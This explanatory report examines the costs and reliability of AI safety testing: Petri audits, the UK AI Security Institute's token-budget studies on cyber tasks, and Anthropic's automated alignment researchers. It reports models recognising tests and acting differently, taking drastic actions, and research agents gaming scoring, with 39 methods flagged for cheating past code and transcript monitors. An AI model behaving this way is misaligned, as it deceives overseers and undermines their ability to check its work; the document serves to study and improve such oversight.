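The savings on reading are larger. A transcript of 30,000 tokens is roughly 22,000 words and takes about an hour and a half to read, so one person would need about 255 hours to read all 170 transcripts from a default audit. At $200,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, that would cost $25,500, compared with $38 for the judge. Somebody still has to read some of the transcripts, though. Spending ten minutes on each of 20 flagged transcripts and reading another ten in full would take a researcher about 18 hours and cost $1,800, nearly four times the token bill for the whole audit.

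Automation helps less with ideas for scenarios. Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic ones from nothing, but good at varying one that a person has written. For Petri 2.0, the team spent most of its seed-writing time listing possible behaviours and situations. They then tried drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrote the seeds that the auditor had misunderstood.

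### Can testers trust the judge and the auditor?

When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice in Anthropic's preliminary experiments, the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 appeared to favour OpenAI's models. It rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. As a judge, o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and underrated serious cases. A second judge from another company is an inexpensive safeguard, since Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains how to rescore existing transcripts without rerunning the audit. In the example above, this would cost about another $38.

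Small judges are cheaper still, but some are unreliable. Gautam and colleagues compared several with GPT-5 in SimpleAudit, their own auditing tool. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as serious. The figure was close to 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, while GPT-5's verdict differed from its own earlier one in 4% of cases. These larger judges may therefore be good enough for a group with its own hardware. However, the comparison only measures agreement with GPT-5, which could be wrong in the same way every time.

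Checking a judge against human labels takes more work, and researchers often check only one part of what it judges. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts by hand to test how well judges noticed when a target suspected it was being tested. At least one judge had already flagged each transcript, so the labels can't show how many cases all the judges missed. The researchers did not check the judges' misbehaviour scores against human labels.

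A judge agrees better with human labels when it scores one dimension at a time, but Petri's default judge scores all of them in a single reading. Scoring 38 dimensions separately would take 38 readings of every transcript and raise the reading cost in the example from $26 to about $970 before discounts, twice the price of the entire audit. A programme with a limited budget should probably score separately only the few dimensions that matter most.

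The auditor also affects the results. In SimpleAudit, a stronger auditor drove even the safer models towards low scores, and with GPT-5 as the auditor the differences between them almost disappeared. An aggressive auditor helps find faults but can make it impossible to tell which model is better. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's auditor a real codebase sometimes reduced the misbehaviour it drew out, and that showing it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit. Two groups that audit the same model with different materials may therefore reach different conclusions.

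Some audits fail. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target in about 10% of the pilot's transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Meridian Labs tells users to look first at the dimensions that measure audit quality, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, and to open the transcript whenever one of these scores is poor.

### The cost of realism

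A target that recognises a test is a more serious problem, because the audit can still look successful. Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked 5.8 times as many questions. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that in 17% to 21% of the UK institute's audits of some models, the model said it suspected it was being tested. Other models may have suspected it without saying so.

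For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many of the scenarios by hand and added a model that rejects implausible actions by the auditor. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models recognised that they were being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought this was probably because the temptations had become less obvious and some models had failed to notice them. A lower score in the new version is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour.

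Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by using more compute. At every turn, the auditor drafted four versions of its next action. A second copy of the target criticised each draft twice, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. To measure the effect, they showed the target one audit and one genuine conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the audits were perfect imitations, the target would choose them half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit in 10% of pairs before the change and 26% after. For GPT-5.5 the figure rose from 1% to 6%, so it could still nearly always tell the difference.

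The method is expensive. It costs somewhat more than letting the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30. The longer audits drew out more misbehaviour but were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend them for finding as many faults as possible in current models, which they think rarely behave well just to pass a test. If testers suspect that a model does this, the money is better spent on realism.

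Realism also changed which faults appeared. In the realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with harm hidden in routine work, and its overall misbehaviour score rose. GPT-5.5's score fell, largely because these audits lacked the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic action. A cheaper, less realistic audit can therefore make one model look too safe and another too dangerous, and running it more times would not correct this.

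In coding scenarios, the team also used an add-on called DISH, which runs the target inside the real software that developers use, such as Claude Code. The UK institute had only imitated this software. DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but its effect on most other targets was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Who uses Petri, and what a free tool changes

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of Petri to test Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic says the early users also included participants in two research training programmes, MATS and its own Fellows programme.

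Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also maintains Inspect, the testing software Petri runs on. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that others would regard its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with a team at the UK institute. The handover removes a conflict of interest, since Anthropic no longer controls the tool that compares its models with its competitors'.

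Audits can still depend on Anthropic after the transfer. The examples in the documentation use Claude models as both auditor and judge, and Anthropic wrote the original judge's instructions with Claude Opus 4.1 in mind. Anthropic also provided most of the computing for Ahlqvist and colleagues' research on improving the tool, and one of its employees helped supervise the work. A group that wants to avoid this dependence can choose other models, but then has to check them itself.

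Small groups benefit mainly because they no longer need engineers to build a simulator first. A researcher with a few hundred dollars can run the default audit on a public model. Auditing five models with five repeats each would cost about $11,800 at the assumed full price, which an ordinary research grant could cover. SimpleAudit is also free and can run entirely on a group's own computers. It used about 40% fewer tokens than Petri in the Norwegian comparison, but it has no special measures against models that recognise a test.

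The group still has to write scenarios for its own question and check the judge's scoring on them. Meridian Labs warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. The software doesn't include access to unreleased models, so most small groups can start auditing a model only after its public release.

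## Longer tasks and larger token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

A Petri audit stops after 30 turns by default. Some of the hacking tasks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI agents take much longer, and in 2026 AISI reported that its results depended on how long it let the agents work.

Evaluators often give a run a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may use. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, whether the model was stuck or close to an answer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore treats a score as one point on a curve that rises with the budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

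### How far scores rise with the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests by the institute and Irregular, an AI security company. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget per run rose from 10 million tokens to the maximum of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the increase than older ones.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In a hypothetical example from the institute, a model succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that would take another 100 million.

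AISI also measures the effect with the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has an 80% chance of success, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. On the institute's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

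Such estimates come from a curve fitted to the results, and other curves are possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares three curves using similar data on 26 models, collected by METR, a non-profit evaluator. The curves are nearly identical for the strongest models, so the choice of curve probably matters less here than the token budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended the run if the model kept repeating itself. The table compares the usual budget in published tests with the budget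 in this study.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
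| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because published tests already allow large budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The institute suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 tasks.

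The scoring rule also affects these curves. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by the best answer the model submitted, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, so the curves could never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. The lower bound therefore applies to the best answer a model gives during a run, which may be better than its final answer. Scoring the best answer is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but it is less suited to medical advice.

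### When is a budget large enough?

According to METR (2026), a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if the curve of performance against spending reliably flattens early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, which is some evidence that curves flatten eventually. Other researchers also record scores over a range of budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems a target of 100 million tokens for each of 14 problems and recorded each submission's score and the tokens used up to that point. For security tasks, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) limits runs by cost and tracks how the success rate changes with the limit.

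AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to distinguish a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. Its approach is to check whether a larger budget still brings harder tasks within the model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test of this kind on the overall score:

Growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

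A curve counts as flat if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the second half of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

However, the test is sensitive to chance. Each model has 355 runs (five on each of 71 cyber tasks), and two late successes are enough for its curve to count as rising. Finding a dependable minimum budget would require many repeat runs at the largest and most expensive setting.

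Readers often cannot tell whether a token budget was large enough. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 did not report one.

### Human working time and tokens

AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. The relation is a power law:

Tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ

Here c is a constant, and the fitted exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. The data cover 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and each point shows the fewest tokens any of the models used to complete a task.

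A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the power law held from there, a 200-hour task would need at least 150 million to 300 million tokens. AISI also reports that one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks. MirrorCode is a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs.

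Running out of tokens is only one reason models fail, though. With a token budget 20 times larger, the 80% time horizon grew only sevenfold, rather than in proportion to the budget.

The institute cautions that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that it has tested the relation in only two fields. HealthBench shows that more tokens do not help with every kind of task. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.644 for GPT-5.4, with human solving time explaining about 54% of the variation. That study counted only the tokens the model generated and left out problems the model usually failed, so its exponent is not directly comparable with AISI's.

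AISI's illustration is hard to reconcile with its exponent. In it, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. Taken literally, going from a minute to an hour multiplies the working time by 60 and the tokens by 1,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. The figures fit an exponent of 1 only if "thousands" means several hundred thousand. The data may also understate how steeply token use rises, because they exclude tasks that need more tokens than the limit and so have no successful run. AISI describes the paper behind the exponent as forthcoming.

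### What larger budgets cost

The table shows the cost of testing one model on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, if every run uses its whole token budget and input and output tokens cost an average of $1 per million.

| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2.50 | $2,500 |
| 50 million | $50 | $50,000 |
| 1 billion | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The assumed price is realistic for a run that uses its full budget. AISI's most expensive run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60. The average was about $10, which would bring the cost of 1,000 runs down to about $10,000. If every run in the larger study had used its full budget, the total would have been 329 billion tokens, or $329,000, but most runs ended early. Except on TerminalBench, no more than 8% of runs used their full budget.

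Several short attempts can sometimes replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used a benchmark's whole budget with ten runs that used a tenth of it each, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The advantage was generally smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with the budget split. A programme still needs at least some long runs for long tasks in which each step builds on the last.

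Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's hypothetical example, this is $2 / 0.05 = $40 at 2 million tokens and at most $50 / 0.30 = $167 at 50 million. The smaller budget has the lower cost per success, but testing at that budget misses most of what the model can do. The measure is therefore more useful for estimating an attacker's costs than for finding a model's limits.

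### Misbehaviour that appears late in a run

None of these studies measured alignment, so applying their results to alignment tests is an inference. A capped alignment test would miss failures that occur late in a run, just as capped capability tests miss late successes. An agent might work for hours before finding a password it should not use, or start to cheat only after many honest attempts have failed.

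If an agent had a 0.1% chance of exceeding its authority per million tokens, a thousand runs of 2.5 million tokens would produce two or three cases for $2,500. A thousand runs of 50 million tokens would produce about 49 for $50,000. Each case would cost about $1,000 to find at either length, so longer runs would have no advantage.

Now suppose the agent never does this in the first 10 million tokens. The long runs would still produce about 39 cases, but the short runs would produce none, even if the full $50,000 were spent on 20,000 of them. By the 3/n rule, 20,000 clean runs would put the rate below 0.015%. That bound would be valid for short runs but badly misleading for long ones, where the true rate is 3.9%.

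Testers could reduce the cost by saving the state of one run at 10 million tokens and continuing from it many times, much as Petri's auditor rolls back a conversation. At the assumed price, 100 continuations of 5 million tokens would cost $510 including the original run, compared with $1,500 for 100 separate runs of 15 million. However, all the continuations would share one history, so they would provide little evidence about how often an agent reaches that state.

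Transcripts of long runs are also much harder to check. Most of the 50 million tokens are text that the model rereads. If it rereads 100,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, the run has about 500 steps and a transcript of 500,000 tokens. At the reading speed assumed for the Petri audits, a person would need 25 hours to read it, at a cost of $2,500, or 50 times the cost of the run. A judge model at $5 per million tokens could read it for $2.50, but might have to read it in parts and miss connections between them.

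Compaction can also lead an agent to break a restriction in its original instructions, because the summary of its earlier work may leave the restriction out. Testers would need to keep the summaries to distinguish this from deliberate disobedience.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheaper runs

AISI says it is developing ways to estimate a model's performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, and it lists the problem among its open questions. Other researchers have tried related methods on capability benchmarks:

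- *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates a model's ability from easy questions and uses it to predict how success on hard ones grows with repeated attempts. The forecasts closely matched the measured results.
- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how models perform with different amounts of help. This predicted benchmark accuracy better than a measure of capability alone.
- *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts during a run whether the agent will succeed and stops once the prediction is confident enough. It saved tokens on three agent benchmarks while largely preserving success rates and rankings.

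These methods may not carry over to alignment evaluations. *Hinted Scaling Laws* leaves safety evaluations to future work, and a hint about a temptation could change how the model behaves. Stopping a run early would also miss any misbehaviour that would have come later. Forecasts need early signs, and a behaviour that starts abruptly after 10 million tokens may not give any.

AISI has released optstop, free software described in its *Optimal stopping* that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried it in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned repeats. It saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions marked right or wrong, it saved 59% to 84%, which would reduce the cost of a $50,000 test to between $8,000 and $20,500.

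The trial used short public benchmarks, so the savings on long agent tasks could be different. It also aimed for an interval five percentage points wide, which is far too wide for measuring rare misbehaviour. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the measured width by five before comparing it with the target, so the real interval has to be narrower than one point. But one point is still ten times a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. An alignment tester would have to set a stricter target and score misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0. With the scores reversed, a well-behaved model would have a rate near 100%, and the tool would not multiply the width.

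### The institute's money, staff and access

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose research plans to 2029/30 give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026 without specifying a period, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists it among the Budget's measures. If spread evenly over the four years from 2026/27, the £120 million would raise the annual budget to £90 million.

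The institute says it has over 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total staff at roughly 100, some of them from British intelligence agencies. At an assumed £150,000 each, including pensions and other overheads, 100 people would cost £15 million, a quarter of the basic annual budget.

DSIT's plans give one total for the institute, with no separate line for computing, but 1,000 runs at the full price of $50 each would cost less than 0.1% of £60 million, and 1,000 runs of a billion tokens each would cost less than 2%. A shortage of skilled staff or of time before a model's release is therefore more likely to limit ordinary tests than the price of tokens. The institute also needs reliable computers to run the environments agents work in. McFadyen and colleagues gave each TerminalBench run its own isolated environment on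 a cluster and repeated any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

AISI tests leading systems before their public release. For example, Anthropic gave it two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. The institute's position in government may help it get such access. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, mentions direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with leading developers. The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

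The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years. AISI's basic budget is more than six times as large. A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need close to $100 million.

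CAISI could still afford large token budgets for a few models. Testing ten models with 1,000 runs each, at 50 million tokens per run, would cost at most $500,000, or 5% of its $10 million in 2026 funding. Staff are a tighter constraint, since the entire $10 million would pay for only 50 people at $200,000 each. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit the experts it needs because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

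## Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute can probably afford tokens more easily than it can find skilled staff. Anthropic has tried to ease the same staff shortage by having AI agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers, do some of the research. In two studies from 2026, copies of Claude proposed ways to train a model, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. Each idea they try has to be evaluated, so automating the research also means paying for many more evaluations.

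### The April study: one problem with one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, and researchers use those labels, including the wrong ones, to train a stronger model. The aim is for the stronger model to end up much better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

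The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's test result. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if all its labels had been correct. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

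Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents' work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents cost less per hour than the two people but more in total. If the people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, which would cost $11,200 at the $100 an hour implied by the salary assumed earlier. The agents had seven times as many hours and were free to invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. Using agents saved money only if people would also have needed 800 hours, which would cost $80,000 and take two people ten weeks.

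The $18,000 appears to cover only the successful team, whose agents each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. The nine agents in a second team were given no suggestions and soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Wen and colleagues also drew on many earlier development runs.

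The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods to suit the test data. On new data, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the coding results worse.

The team then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. The April study provides no evidence that experiments on small models reduced the work needed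 on a commercial one.

### The August study: ten failures and 1,601 methods

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave the agents more varied problems. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and their weights are public.

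Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent shared the score with the others. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

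A method's score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

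These gains extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods did better in nearly all the Petri audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Using several benchmarks was important. One team had only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −12% on a third, meaning the model got worse on the third.

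Good benchmarks take human work. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The ten failures required at least 40 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including those hidden from the agents. At two minutes per question or response and $100 an hour, checking 40 would take 67 hours and cost $6,700, excluding the benchmarks the team rejected.

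The study also shows that a small test can miss harm to a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their test of instruction-following had only 200 prompts, so a method could lower the score by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered it, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many prompts for every method tried.

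A programme with less money could stop the search early. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues also ran Petri audits for two failures, deception and prompt injection, on methods from different parts of the ranking. A mid-ranked method did as well as the winner on deception and achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement on prompt injection. They tested only four methods for each failure, so the audits are weak evidence that the later work was unnecessary.

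### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented and scored the ideas.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, while one human idea cost up to $1,200.

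Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents did so about 150 times for most failures. The agents' result is also the best of many noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to develop stronger ideas.

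The scoring rule also put the human researchers at a disadvantage. An idea that improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero, and the researchers could not fix such an idea because they never saw the scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which ideas one compares. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. In the same summary, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

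It is fairer to use the result to decide what people should work on. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each started from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. For problems like these, researchers' time is probably better spent building and checking benchmarks than suggesting methods.

### What the August study cost

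Chen and colleagues published hourly prices but no total. The figures in the table below are calculated from theirs, using a chip price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Denain and Wu (2026) assume that range for the H800, a similar chip, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The last two rows cover an additional experiment in which 12 agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. Each agent had eight H100 chips.

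| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, ten main searches | 10 × 5 × 48 hours × $4 | at most $9,600 |
| Training, ten main searches | 1,601 × 0.5 = about 800 H200-hours | $1,200 to $2,400 |
| Human researchers' time | 30 ideas × 8 hours × $150 | at most $36,000 |
| Agents, two larger searches | 2 × 12 × 168 hours × $4 | $16,100 |
| Chips, two larger searches | 2 × 12 × 8 × 168 = 32,256 H100-hours | $48,400 to $96,800 |

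The ten main searches cost at most $12,000 for agents and training, most of it for the agents. In the larger searches, the chips cost at least three times as much as the agents. Cheap agent labour matters less as the target model grows, because each experiment needs more computing whether a person or an agent designs it.

The table leaves out several items, including scoring, for which Chen and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes per method. If every method took that long on one chip, scoring would add another 800 hours.

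The larger searches needed far more audit conversations, about 311,000 in total, because the team scored 567 trained models submitted by the agents, using 548 conversations for each. At the $2.77 calculated earlier for a full-length Petri audit, these would cost $861,000. The actual cost was presumably much lower, since the conversations may have been short and the models cheap to run. But even at a tenth of that price, scoring would have cost five times as much as the agents.

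The table also omits the monitors, the literature search, any set-ups that failed, and the 60 searches that tested human guidance. If each of those 60 searches used five agents for the full 48 hours, they cost up to $57,600 in model use, six times as much as the main searches. The table also excludes the authors' salaries. Three people working for three months each at $200,000 a year would cost $150,000, more than 12 times the bill for the ten main searches. Somebody repeating the study with the finished software could avoid much of this expense.

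### Monitoring costs grow with every experiment

Agents may break the rules to raise their score. In the April study, Anthropic disqualified entries that had gamed the scoring, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the methods the agents used. The August study therefore had two layers of monitoring.

The first layer runs before training. One monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's code and checks that it does not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the agent's written description and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. If the agent edits approved code, the code needs approval again, and the scoring program rejects any unapproved method.

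The second layer runs after the search has finished. A monitor reads the full record of the agent's work on each method, including its written reasoning. These records are too long to read at once, so the monitor splits each one into parts, scores and summarises each part, and then combines the summaries. The scores measure how suspicious each part is. One highly suspicious part flags the whole record, which Claude Opus 4.8 then reviews in full.

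Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and none of these became the reported solution to a failure.

A programme builds the monitoring software once but pays to run it on every experiment. The August study needed at least 3,202 code checks, two for each method, as well as 1,601 readings of the agents' records. If each record contained 500,000 tokens and the monitor cost $3 per million tokens, reading all the records would cost about $2,400, adding 25% to the agents' maximum bill of $9,600. Doubling the number of experiments would double both amounts.

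For comparison, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for the monitoring it introduced in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was monitoring different work, so the similarity to the 25% is a coincidence, but both figures suggest that a programme should budget for monitoring from the start.

The monitors may also miss some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Using the same model as both researcher and code checker is another weakness, since it may miss the same errors in both roles.

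People could check the monitor by reading a random sample of unflagged records. By the 3/n rule, finding no cheating in 300 of them would show that fewer than 1% of the unflagged records contained cheating. Reading them would take 450 hours and cost $45,000 at an hour and a half per record, the time estimated earlier for a much shorter Petri transcript. The sample would not have to grow with the number of experiments, but the team would need a new one whenever it changed the agents or the monitor.

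### What outsiders can copy

Anthropic has released the code for both studies, and the main experiments used models that anyone can download. A university group could repeat the search for one failure by running five agents for 48 hours, which would cost $960. Training 160 methods would add 80 chip-hours, or $120 to $240. The total is about $1,200, excluding scoring and monitoring, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The group would still depend on a company for the agents unless it ran them on a public model.

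The larger searches would cost between $64,500 and $113,000 for agents and chips alone. This is more than the Princeton leaderboard's $40,000 computing bill, but a well-funded university laboratory could afford the searches.

Outsiders could not repeat another experiment without Anthropic's help, whatever their budget, because it used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues gave this checkpoint to agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. The checkpoint had received some alignment-related training, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

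The winning set contained only about 2,400 examples. That number may overstate the method's efficiency, because the agents were trying to fix ten specific failures and Anthropic's usual training has to cover many more. The 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier audit results, because the agents used Petri scores to choose their best solution, whereas the main study had used Petri as an independent test.

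This experiment is closer to what a company would need before a release than any experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model. It required the weights of an unreleased model and enough computing power to train it repeatedly. The study does not give the experiment's cost. Even a well-funded outside group could only ask for access or try the same method on the largest public models.

### Problems without a benchmark

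Bowkis and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems that people find hard to judge, because the agents' mistakes may go unnoticed. If no test can show whether an answer is right, producing answers faster may simply produce more errors that nobody catches.

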